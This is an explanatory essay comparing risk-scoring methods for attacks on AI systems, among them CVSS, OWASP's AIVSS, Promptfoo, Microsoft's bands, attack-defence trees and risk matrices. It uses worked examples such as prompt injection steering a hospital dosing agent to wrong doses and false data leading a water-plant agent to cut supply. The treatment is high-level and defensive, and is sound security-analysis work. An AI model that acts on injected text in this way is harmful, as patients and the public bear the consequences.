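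Two CVSS questions partly reflect how often an attack works. In version 3.1, according to the Eclipse Foundation, "attack complexity" is low if the attacker's code works every time and high if the attack needs preparation or several attempts. Version 4.0 adds "attack requirements", which covers conditions the attacker may not control. The security company Sysdig gives the example of Dirty COW, a Linux flaw that an attacker can exploit only by winning a race between two operations, which may take many tries. Each question has only two possible answers, so an attack that works half the time can get the same answer as one that works once in ten thousand attempts.

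The arithmetic of version 3.1 shows how little that answer can change. The exploitability part of the score is

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

where the four letters stand for attack vector, attack complexity, privileges required and user interaction. Consider a flaw that anyone can exploit over a network, with no privileges and no help from a user, and that seriously corrupts data. It scores 7.5 if attack complexity is low and 5.9 if it is high. Unreliability can therefore take 1.6 points off this score, however rarely the attack succeeds.

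The CVSS base score was not designed to do more than this. A heading in the guide reads "Measures Severity, not Risk", where severity includes ease of exploitation as well as how bad the outcome is. Users can refine the score with threat metrics, which cover whether attackers already exploit the flaw, and environmental metrics, which describe their own systems. Rapid7 (2023), another security company, says the refined score comes much closer to risk. But according to FIRST, the calculation uses the worst case for any of these values that nobody has supplied.

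A newer method builds on CVSS 4.0. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current draft of the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to 19 March 2026. OWASP starts from the CVSS base score and adds an "uplift" for what the agent can do:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

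The ten factors are autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, non-determinism, opacity, lasting memory, changing identity, work with other agents and self-modification. Each factor scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if nobody knows of an exploit. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or absent safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones.

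In one of OWASP's examples, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a water-treatment plant. The agent shuts off the city's water and starts a decontamination. The CVSS score is 6.9 and the factors add up to 7.5:

uplift = 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 2.26

AIVSS = (6.9 + 2.26) × 1 = 9.2

OWASP recognises that an attack on an agent may work only some of the time, and writes that assessment has to shift from "exploitability" to "probability". But its equation has no term for probability. Variable behaviour affects the score only through the non-determinism factor, which can raise the score but never lower it. In the water example, the score would be 9.0 with that factor at 0 and 9.3 with it at 1.

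The effect is larger when the CVSS score is low. In another example, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant with no relevant tools into giving inaccurate answers. The attack scores 2.1 on CVSS but 7.1, or "high", on AIVSS. If the assistant behaved predictably, so that the attack always worked, the AIVSS score would be 6.3, or "medium". A variable system is harder to test and protect, which is an argument for raising the score. That difficulty makes the success rate less certain, but it doesn't justify leaving the rate out.

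### A score that uses the measured rate

Promptfoo's *Risk Scoring* describes the scoring method used in a commercial tool for testing LLM applications. The method adds four components, with p as the success rate measured in the test.

| Component | Points |
|---|---|
| Impact | 1 for low, 2 for medium, 3 for high, 4 for critical |
| Exploitability | 0 if no attempt succeeded, otherwise 1.5 + 2.5p |
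| Human factor | b × (0.8 + 0.2p), where b is 1.5 for a low-complexity attack, 1 for medium, 0.5 for high and 0 if only automated tools can carry it out |
| Complexity penalty | 0.1 + 0.4p for a low-complexity attack that a person can carry out, otherwise 0 |

Suppose an assessor rates the attack on the dosing agent as critical in impact and medium in complexity, and the attack on the shop assistant as low in both.

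| Component | Dosing agent (p = 0.5%) | Shop assistant (p = 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Exploitability | 1.51 | 3.00 |
| Human factor | 0.80 | 1.38 |
| Complexity penalty | 0 | 0.34 |
| Total | 6.31 | 5.72 |

Both totals fall in the medium band (4.0 to 6.9), for which Promptfoo suggests a repair within 30 to 90 days. The order of the scores happens to match that of the expected losses, $49,000 and $30,000. However, the score and the expected loss respond very differently to changes in the success rate. The next table varies p for the dosing agent and keeps all other inputs the same, including the ten attempts per campaign.

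| Success rate per attempt | Expected loss per year | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | 4.80 | Medium |
| 0.0001% | about $10 | 6.30 | Medium |
| 0.5% | about $49,000 | 6.31 | Medium |
| 5% | about $401,000 | 6.44 | Medium |
| 50% | about $999,000 | 7.65 | High |
| 100% | $1 million | 9.00 | Critical |

When the success rate rises from one in a million attempts to one in 200, the expected loss grows about 5,000-fold and the score rises by 0.01 points. An increase from 50% to 100% raises the score by 1.35 points but hardly changes the expected loss, because at least one of ten attempts is almost certain to succeed at either rate.

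Because the score jumps between 0% and the next row, it depends on how many attempts the tester makes. If the true rate is 0.5%, ten attempts have a 5% chance of at least one success, and 300 attempts have a 78% chance. A hospital that tests more thoroughly is therefore more likely to see its agent's score rise by 1.5 points, even though the agent has not changed. Promptfoo gives points for any success so that low rates still count, but this treats nearly all rare failures alike.

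### What counts as a consequence

CVSS describes impact as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Version 4.0 scores each of these twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for "subsequent" systems that the attack reaches through it. This change suits agents such as the dosing agent, whose text does no harm until it reaches a pump. OWASP advises assessors to consider every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools, its delegated tasks and its messages to other agents.

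The answers still depend on where the assessor draws the boundary. In the water-treatment example, the assessors recorded high impact on the vulnerable system and none on subsequent systems, even though the attack cuts off a city's water. Counting the water supply as a subsequent system would probably have raised the base score.

These categories also describe damage to data and services rather than injury. Under version 3.1, the dosing agent would score 5.9 if an assessor gave it high integrity impact and high attack complexity. The shop assistant would score 5.3 with low integrity impact and low attack complexity, but an assessor who decided that a rude reply does not harm confidentiality, integrity or availability would have to give it zero. The number of customers who see the reply would not affect either score.

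Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced a scheme that adds AI flaws to the company's existing severity bands. In the current version, prompt injection is "critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without that user doing anything. If the user has to click at least once, it is "important", one band lower. Microsoft does not assign a severity to offensive language, incitement or content about self-harm, and only decides whether such reports are in scope for investigation.

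Under this scheme, the dosing agent's flaw could be rated critical at a success rate of 0.5%, while the shop assistant's insults would get no severity rating at any success rate. Those results suit the two cases as stipulated. The scheme works less well if a text-only assistant tells a person in crisis to harm themselves, because it has no severity bands for that kind of failure, even though the person could die.

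Microsoft considers ease of exploitation when rating severity, but publishes no success rate at which the band should change. However, a flaw that lets an attacker infer something about a model's training data counts only if the attacker can reach a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy. Its severity then depends on how sensitive the data are. For example, reconstructing confidential training records is "important", while reconstructing public ones is "low".

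Promptfoo sets impact by type of vulnerability, and its defaults can reverse the order of the running cases. It rates harmful content as critical and prompt injection as high. The shop assistant's insults would score 8.72 if classified as harmful content, while the dosing agent would score 5.31 under prompt injection. Enterprise customers can change the defaults, and a hospital would need to, because the type of attack does not determine how the attacked system could harm a patient.

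Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, avoid this problem by starting from the harm. They model a healthcare assistant and draw an *attack-defence tree* for each of three goals an attacker might have: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and cutting off access to records. The goal is at the root, and the branches show the steps that lead to it and the defences that make each step harder. Every step gets a CVSS exploitability value, but only the goal gets an impact value.

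The separation prevents double counting. A stolen login can help an attacker change a treatment or read a record. If the login had its own impact value, the analyst would add it to the impact of the changed treatment or the leak and count the same harm twice. In the tree, the login has the same exploitability in both cases, and the impact is counted once, at the end, much like C in the expected-loss calculation.

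The impact values barely distinguish the goals. Nagaraja and Bahsi give each goal a high impact on one of the three CVSS properties and none on the other two, which adds 3.60 points to every goal's score. Unsafe clinical guidance therefore gets the same impact score as a denial of access to records. To compare consequences, a hospital would have to replace these values with an estimate of harm to patients.

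### How much credit controls receive

In the running example, the pump's limit and the nurse's check together cut the dosing agent's expected loss by a factor of 100. But under AIVSS, controls can lower the agent's score by at most a third.

| Safeguards in the water-treatment example | Mitigation factor | AIVSS score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or none | 1.00 | 9.2 | Critical |
| Partial | 0.83 | 7.6 | High |
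| Strong | 0.67 | 6.1 | Medium |

OWASP says it set the floor of 0.67 because even tested safeguards cannot fully account for agents' emergent and non-deterministic behavior, so some risk always remains. It describes the figure as a provisional value that the designers agreed on and that field data may change. It tells assessors to use 1 unless they can show that the safeguards work, which is close to setting an untested control's probability of failure to 1.

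The premise is sound, but it does not imply any particular number. A control that fails one time in 10 and a control that fails one time in 10,000 both leave some risk, and both get 0.67 if they count as strong.

The floor can also affect the order of two findings. With strong safeguards, the water-treatment agent scores 6.1 and ranks below the unprotected online assistant that gives inaccurate answers, which scores 7.1. That order could be right if the plant's safeguards almost never fail. But the equation also gives it if they fail one time in ten and the assistant's errors are trivial, and then the order would be wrong.

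Promptfoo has no term for downstream controls. They affect its score only through the measured success rate, and only if the tester attacks the whole application and counts an attempt as successful when it gets past them. With the pump connected to block nine in ten wrong doses, the dosing agent's rate falls from 0.5% to 0.05% per attempt, but its score falls only from 6.31 to 6.30. Microsoft's bands could reflect a human check only if the company treated a nurse's approval as a user's click. The flaw would then be "important" instead of "critical", however carefully the nurse checked.

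FDA gives controls a much larger role. In its 2016 guidance, it tells manufacturers to judge whether the risk of patient harm is *controlled* or *uncontrolled*, considering how likely an exploit is and how it would affect the device and the patient. Manufacturers judge the risk that remains after compensating controls and other safeguards, so they can still count a working pump limit when they follow the convention of setting an unknown probability of harm to one. For the dosing agent, controls can therefore lower the assessed risk a great deal, even though the rarity of the failure does not lower it.

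The result has only two values because it supports a decision about reporting. According to FDA, most security updates count as routine improvements that need no advance notice to the agency, while a small subset of fixes, for flaws that may endanger health, do require the manufacturer to notify it. A two-valued result is enough for that purpose. It cannot rank two uncontrolled risks, and it does not apply to the shop assistant, which has no patients. (A note on the current cover of the guidance asks manufacturers to check it against the revised quality-system rules that took effect in February 2026.)

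Nagaraja and Bahsi tested how combinations of defences change a score. In their tree for interfering with medical procedures, an attacker who uses prompt injection first needs one of five ways in, such as stealing a login or infecting a clinician's computer, and then has to get the injected text to work. When any one of several steps will do, they use the highest exploitability, because an attacker would choose the easiest step. When the attacker needs several steps, they use the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attacker. They then add the impact of 3.60 and round up to get the score.

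| Defences | Easiest way in | Injection step | Whole path | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Tie sessions to known devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Harden all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Add guardrails to prompts only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Harden all five ways in and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

Human approval leaves the score at 5.3, although it is among the most expensive controls in the study. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this an advantage of the method, because it shows where more spending would no longer make the path harder. They still recommend human approval as a last resort for high-impact actions.

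This result comes from taking the minimum instead of a product. For the pump's limit and the nurse's check, the same rule would give a 10% chance that both fail, as if they always failed together. If they are independent, the nurse catches nine in ten of the wrong rates that the pump accepts, and the minimum leaves this out.

Taking the maximum instead understates the attacker's overall chance of success. If an attacker tried five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance of getting in would be 41%, but the maximum would be 10%. CVSS exploitability values are not probabilities, so these rules can help compare paths through one system but cannot be used to estimate S or F.

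Alerts, logs and audits do not change the scores in the study. They can shorten an attack and reduce the loss, but they do not make a single successful exploit harder, so Nagaraja and Bahsi discuss them separately. For the dosing agent, this method would leave out a monitor that brings a nurse to the pump in time, though such a monitor belongs in F.

### Why so many scores end up close together

Adding points is not in itself a mistake. Taking logarithms turns the expected-loss calculation into a sum:

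log R = log A + log S + log F + log C

In base-10 logarithms, the dosing agent scores 1.3 − 1.3 − 2.0 + 6.7 = 4.7, and the shop assistant scores 4.0 − 0.2 + 0 + 0.7 = 4.5. The difference of 0.2 means the dosing agent's loss is about 1.6 times as large. An additive score could therefore rank failures correctly if one point always stood for the same multiple of risk.

On the published scales, a point does not always represent the same multiplicative change. With the losses assumed here, the three points between low and critical impact in Promptfoo represent a millionfold difference, or a factor of 100 per point. The exploitability component, however, rises in proportion to the success rate, not its logarithm, so an increase from 60% to 100%, less than a doubling, adds a whole point. To give every tenfold change in the success rate equal weight, the scale would need room for rates of one in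 a thousand, one in a million and below.

AIVSS compresses scores in another way, because the uplift closes part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. In the water example it closes 73% of that gap, so the AIVSS scores of any two flaws in agents with those same factors would be only 27% as far apart as their CVSS scores. Across OWASP's ten worked examples, CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and AIVSS scores from 7.1 to 10.0.

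Seven of the ten examples are critical. OWASP warns that the scores only show order, so the step from 5 to 6 may not equal the step from 9 to 10. It tells users not to average scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. A team that follows this advice has a seven-way tie at the top of the list, so the factor scores may be more useful than the total. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw.

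Scores also cluster in the healthcare study, where 13 of the 15 attack paths score 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their focus on severe attacks that are easy to launch over a network, scored before any defences are added. They say that equal scores do not mean equal risks, and that the change in a score after adding a defence is more informative than the score itself.

Before these newer methods appeared, researchers had found little variation in the scores that general-purpose methods gave to attacks on language models. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) applied four such methods to 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types, in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*. On CVSS, 55 of the 56 got the same attack vector, "network". On DREAD, an older method that rates each of five properties out of ten, the damage ratings varied by less than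 10% within five of the seven types. Ratings for reproducibility, the property closest to a success rate, varied more, by 21% among prompt injections and 18% among jailbreaks that use a model's internal data.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest adding success rates, including the chance of success over repeated attempts. Their findings about variation need some caution because they scored attack techniques rather than attacks on particular deployments, so differences in authority and controls could hardly appear. Three language models proposed the ratings and the researchers checked the averages, which may have pulled scores towards the middle. When they tried this procedure on nine known software flaws, the CVSS answers all matched the existing human ones for seven of them.

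### The case against risk matrices, and for them

A risk matrix is a grid of probability and severity bands with a rating in each cell. FDA's guidance suggests a grid that uses exploitability instead of probability. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that risk matrices often fail at the comparison they are meant to support.

Cox also objects that very different risks can share a cell. Suppose a cell covers harm that occurs between once a century and once in a thousand years, costing between $1 million and $10 million each time. Expected losses in that cell range from $1,000 to $100,000 a year. The dosing agent, at $49,000 a year, belongs in it, but a failure with an expected loss of $2,000 a year could too. The shop assistant's $30,000 is also within that range, so knowing the dosing agent's cell is not enough to determine which of the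 two systems has the larger expected loss. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can clearly order fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

He also showed that a matrix can put a smaller risk above a larger one. His point can be illustrated with a matrix that has two bands for the chance of harm, split at 50%, and two for the loss, split at $500,000. A failure with a 38% chance of costing $370,000 rates "low" because both values are in the lower bands, but its expected loss is about $141,000. That is more than twice the $65,000 expected loss of a failure with a 65% chance of costing $100,000, which rates "medium" because its probability is in the upper band.

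Such reversals become more common when severe harms tend to be rare and mild ones frequent. Cox found that a matrix can then do worse than choosing at random. The dosing agent and the shop assistant fit this pattern, which may be common among AI systems because organisations usually put more safeguards around the dangerous ones.

Defenders of matrices and bands argue that bands are quick to assign, which matters to a team with hundreds of reports. They also argue that bands may be more consistent, since two people who would never agree on 0.5% might agree on "rare", and that the precision a band discards may not have existed. For example, doubt about the dosing agent's controls can by itself make its expected loss uncertain by a factor of 100, a range as wide as the cell in the example above.

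Scoring flaws consistently still takes work. At the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, the person who reported a flaw, the project's developers and the security team often score it separately and then talk until they agree. Cox also objected that severity bands involve judgement, so two users can give the same risk opposite ratings. Giving an estimate as a range helps here because it shows uncertainty that a single cell of a risk matrix would leave out.

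The argument that bands save time is strongest for a first sort. Bands can separate rare, mild failures from frequent, severe ones, which leaves a team more time to calculate the mixed cases. The team should not use bands to decide whether a rare overdose outranks a daily insult.

### A decision in place of a score

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score. An assessor answers questions about whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether an attacker can automate the attack, how valuable the target is, how much control the attacker gains and whether the public could be harmed. Each path through the tree ends in a decision about when to act, such as "scheduled" or "immediate". Nobody adds or multiplies ratings, so the method avoids treating ranks as quantities. A reader can also trace the decision back to the answers that led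 to it.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored one attack as "immediate". It had a working demonstration, no automation, a valuable target, total control and a significant effect on public safety. They scored another as "scheduled". It had a working demonstration, automation, a less valuable target, partial control and a minimal effect on safety. If the dosing agent got the first set of answers and the shop assistant got the second, the dosing agent would come first.

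Those answers don't record whether an attack succeeds 0.5% or 60% of the time. The possible answers to the question about exploitation are no known exploit, a demonstration and active attacks, and 53 of the 56 techniques had a demonstration. In the four groups that covered evasion, model extraction, inference about training data, and poisoning, 28 of 32 attacks ended at "immediate", so a decision tree can produce as many ties as a score. This may again be partly because the techniques had no particular target. The language models' SSVC answers were also less reliable than their CVSS answers, and completely matched the existing ones for only one of the nine known flaws.

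OWASP is drafting SSVC trees for AI agents and intends them to be used alongside AIVSS bands. An organisation could also add its own question, such as whether the expected number of serious harmful events, after controls, exceeds one a century (0.01 a year). That would bring the success rate and the controls into the decision without putting a price on an injury. It would also bring back the problem with cut-offs, which is that a small change in an estimate can change the answer. The dosing agent, at 0.0098 wrong doses a year, would fall just below the limit, but it would be just above if the nurse missed 11% of the wrong rates that reach her instead of 10%.

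## When should the calculated order not decide?

With the assumed inputs, the dosing agent ranks above the shop assistant, at about $49,000 a year against $30,000. An organisation may still have good reason not to follow this ranking. The inputs may be too uncertain, or attackers may adapt to the organisation's defences. The average may hide one very large possible loss, or the higher-risk failure may cost much more to repair.

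### When the inputs are uncertain

Suppose the hospital knows only that p, the success rate per attempt, lies between 0.1% and 2%, and that F, the chance that both controls fail, lies between 0.001 and 0.1. The other inputs stay the same. The table shows the dosing agent's expected loss per year.

| Success rate per attempt (p) | F = 0.001 | F = 0.01 | F = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about $1,000 | about $10,000 | about $100,000 |
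| 0.5% | about $4,900 | about $49,000 | about $489,000 |
| 2% | about $18,000 | about $183,000 | about $1.8 million |

The shop assistant's $30,000 is well inside this range. That figure is uncertain too, but its range is much narrower because the retailer has chat logs. The hospital could report "$1,000 to $1.8 million", which is honest but doesn't show how likely each part of the range is.

Monte Carlo simulation fills that gap. A computer draws a value of p and a value of F at random from their ranges, calculates the expected loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws above $30,000 estimates the probability that the dosing agent is the larger risk. The analyst first has to choose how likely each value in a range is. One choice is to make intervals that span the same ratio equally likely, so that F is as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1.

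With that choice for both inputs, the dosing agent has the larger expected loss in 58% of draws. Its median is about $43,000, and 90% of draws fall between about $3,200 and $590,000. The mean is about $130,000, three times the median, because draws with a high p and a high F produce very large losses. Someone ranking by expected loss should compare the mean with $30,000, since expected loss is an average. The hospital should also report the 58%, or a reader may think the order is much more certain than it is.

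These results depend heavily on the distribution the analyst chooses within each range. If every value in each range is equally likely, so that F is ten times as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.001 and 0.01, the probability rises from 58% to 96% and the mean to about $500,000, even though the ranges are unchanged. Running more draws would not remove this dependence, because it reduces only the simulation's random error.

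The inputs p and F may also be positively correlated, since a hospital that neglects one safeguard may neglect others. If they rise and fall in step, the mean under the first choice nearly doubles to about $250,000, while the probability that the dosing agent ranks first falls slightly, to 55%.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* shows how to build such a simulation from expert opinion. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated each input for one ransomware scenario, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their answers, then answered again. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each answer. In each draw, they took all the inputs from one expert, so that an expert who was pessimistic about every input would produce consistently pessimistic results.

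The researchers also had a language model play five different experts. Its estimates of total risk were lower than the human estimates, and its ranges were narrower, especially for more capable AI attackers. A hospital that asks a model to estimate ranges may therefore get ones that are too narrow. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which they published so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree.

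In their nine scenarios, no single input accounted for most of the uncertainty. For the dosing agent, F matters more than p. The table's left-hand column is entirely below $30,000 and its right-hand column entirely above, so a good enough measurement of F could settle the order by itself if F were below about 0.0016 or above about 0.03. No measurement of p could settle it alone, because every row has values on both sides of $30,000.

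The hospital should therefore test the pump first. Suppose the pump rejects 300 out of 300 realistic test rates, which supports a miss rate of at most 1%. The shop assistant would then rank first even if p were 2%, as long as the nurse misses no more than 16% of the rates that the pump accepts.

Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that information has no value if it cannot change a decision, even if it makes predictions more accurate. If the organisation can repair both systems this month, it doesn't need to know which is riskier.

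### When attackers respond

The formula R = A × S × F × C treats attacks somewhat like equipment faults, which occur at some rate whatever anyone does about them, but attackers can look for weak defences and valuable targets. US agencies have used a similar formula for terrorism, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat is the probability of an attack. Threat corresponds to A and vulnerability to S × F.

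Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argues that this formula can lead defenders to spend money in the wrong places. It leaves out correlations between its terms, its inputs are subjective and ambiguous, and the risks it produces cannot be added together. Above all, he objects to assigning a probability to an intelligent opponent's action instead of modeling how that opponent pursues a goal.

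The correlations can be large. An attacker who studies the hospital would choose both a dangerous drug, which raises C to $9.5 million, and a rate that the pump is likely to accept, which could raise F to 0.06. Together these choices raise the dosing agent's expected loss from $49,000 to about $557,000, even though the model is no easier to attack.

Attackers can also switch to another route when a defence improves. Suppose all 20 campaigns a year reach the dosing agent through referral letters, and the hospital blocks every attack through that route. If the attackers switch to laboratory messages, where a campaign succeeds 4% of the time, the expected loss falls from $49,000 to $40,000, so the repair removes $9,000 rather than the calculated $49,000.

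Past success rates can point to the wrong defence. Brown and Cox give an invented example with two kinds of attack and two kinds of attacker.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B works better for both groups, but attack A looks more dangerous in the bottom row because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defences against attack A. If this pushes everyone towards attack B, the success rate within each group roughly doubles. An organisation could make this mistake if it pools skilled and casual attackers in one log of attacks on its AI systems.

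Keeping the risk assessment secret does not solve the problem, because an attacker may learn things the defender does not know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts each toll to 200,000. The table gives the resulting expected deaths.

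| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Protect heavily against B | Protect lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work, choosing A if both would | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Under the formula, the defender should protect against B, the more likely plan. That is right only if the attacker can learn nothing more. An attacker who discovers that B would fail will switch to A, which is unprotected. Brown and Cox recommend a robust choice, the one with the smallest expected loss in the worst plausible case. Here that means protecting lightly against both plans. Attackers of AI systems can often find out in advance which plans would fail. For example, if the hospital rents a widely available model, an attacker can rent it too and practise on a copy.

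Cox's alternative is a two-level model. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each defence it could buy, calculates the resulting loss, and chooses the defence with the smallest loss. In the referral letter example, the hospital would compare the cost of the repair with a benefit of $9,000 instead of $49,000.

Ezell and colleagues defended the formula in 2010 as "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". In the exchange that followed, Ezell said that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of an attack. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) reply that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they do not have.

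That reply is convincing for a few well-informed attackers, but it matters less for the shop assistant. Its 10,000 campaigns a year are mostly casual attempts by customers who neither know nor care how the retailer ranks its risks. Their number may stay fairly steady from year to year, like a fault rate. The product also sorts hundreds of reports quickly, when nobody has time to model most of them as a contest. It can also be one part of a longer assessment. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, assess consequence, vulnerability and threat in turn, then analyse benefits and costs.

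A reasonable compromise is to use the product as a first screen, then recalculate it with the input values a well-informed attacker would create. For the dosing agent, this gives $557,000 instead of $49,000, which strengthens its position at the top. If the second calculation reverses the order, the team should model the attacker's options before spending much money.

### When one loss could be very large

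Under expected loss, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths ranks the same as one certain death. Safety regulators often add limits that apply regardless of the expected loss.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Those in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable" and usually need no further action. People tolerate a risk in the middle region for its benefits, provided those responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, makes the same concept central to its decisions.

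| Boundary | Risk of death per person per year |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable for workers | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable for members of the public | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable for both | Below 1 in a million |

With 5,000 patients a year, the dosing agent's risk of about one in two million per patient is broadly acceptable on this scale. At the top of the uncertainty range, the risk is about one in 55,000, which is tolerable only if the hospital has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. If the same deaths were spread over 200 patients, each would face a risk of about one in 2,200, which is unacceptable. This kind of limit protects individuals, so the hospital has to calculate the risk for the patients most exposed.

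HSE calls these figures guidelines, and public concern can outweigh them. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for some outdoor-activity providers, even though the historical risk of death was low. The limits also depend partly on whether people chose the risk. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, describes a Dutch proposal that would tolerate a yearly risk of death of one in 100 for mountain climbers but only one in a million for people who live near a factory. Choice is likewise a reason to tolerate the dosing agent's failures less than the shop assistant's insult, since the patient on the pump did not choose the agent and the shop assistant's visitor asked to be insulted.

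Limits on individual risk do not show whether deaths come one at a time or all at once. For that, engineers use a *frequency-number curve*, or FN curve, which plots how often accidents kill at least n people against n. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same chart:

yearly frequency of accidents with n or more deaths ≤ K / n^α

K is the highest frequency allowed for accidents with at least one death, and α sets how fast the limit tightens as the death toll rises. If α is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, which is neutral between one large accident and many small ones. If α is 2, it must be 100 times rarer. The Dutch line for industrial sites has K = 0.001 and α = 2, so accidents with 50 or more deaths should happen no more than once in 2.5 million years. HSE's limit for a major industrial site is once in 5,000 years for the same toll. Authorities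 may exceed the Dutch line if they give reasons, but the 500-fold difference still shows how much such limits depend on judgement.

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that these lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. A system fails if its curve crosses the line at a single point, however safe it is elsewhere, while another can pass by staying just under the line along its whole length, even if it causes more deaths on average. They would instead score each death toll by how bad it is and minimise the average score.

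*Conditional value at risk*, another measure of extreme losses, is the average loss in the worst years, for instance the worst 1%. Two systems from TU Delft's chapter show how it differs from expected loss.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure per year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths per failure | 1 | 100 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average deaths in the worst 1% of years | 1 | 1 |
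| Average deaths in the worst 0.1% of years | 1 | 10 |
| Average deaths in the worst 0.01% of years | 1 | 100 |

System 2 fails in only one hundredth of the worst 1% of years, so its average there is also one death. The difference appears only further into the tail. An organisation that uses this measure therefore has to choose the cut-off before it sees the results, or it could pick one that gives the answer it wants.

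Ranking by average loss in the worst 1% of years puts the dosing agent ahead of the shop assistant for every combination of p and F in the uncertainty range. All of the dosing agent's losses fall in those years, so its average loss in them is $4.9 million. The shop assistant's losses hardly vary, and its average is about $31,000 if the offensive replies are independent of one another. Even at the bottom of the range, where the dosing agent's expected loss is only $1,000 a year, its average in the worst 1% of years is about $100,000.

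Whether to rank that way is a question of values. Standard cost-benefit analysis assigns a fixed sum to each expected death, so it treats one accident that kills 100 people the same as 100 accidents that each kill one. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, review surveys in which people choose between such risks, and find more evidence against an aversion to catastrophe than for it. When researchers asked 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, while 20% thought the single accident was worse.

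Neutrality can also be defended on ethical grounds, because each victim loses as much whether or not others die the same day. Giving catastrophes extra weight sometimes means accepting more deaths in total to avoid many at once. It can also conflict with fairness, because spreading a danger equally over everyone may make it more likely that many people die together.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for extra weight with three imagined problems. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Each has 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would deal with the one-in-a-million problem first, because he thinks losing two-thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. The survivors would also lose much of what they need to recover, such as hospitals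 and food supplies.

The surveys are weak evidence against him. Their questions were hypothetical and mostly involved fewer than 1,000 people, and small changes in wording can reverse the answers. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 72% of people chose a programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 lives over a gamble with the same expected result. When the wording described deaths instead of lives saved, 78% chose the gamble. Rheinberger and Treich discuss the theory that people become numb to large numbers. If that is why respondents give catastrophes so little weight, their answers may show a failure of imagination more than a considered view.

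Extra weight is therefore easiest to defend when a loss would damage the ability to recover from it. A single wrong dose is a tragedy for one family, but the hospital keeps working. A supplier with the same dosing agent in 1,000 hospitals can expect about 2.4 deaths a year at the stipulated rates. The deaths might happen separately in different hospitals, or one attack every 20 years might compromise all the agents together and kill 50 people, which averages 2.5 a year. But such an attack every 20 years is about 250 times as frequent as HSE would tolerate for an industrial site, and it could make every hospital switch off its pumps' software on the same day.

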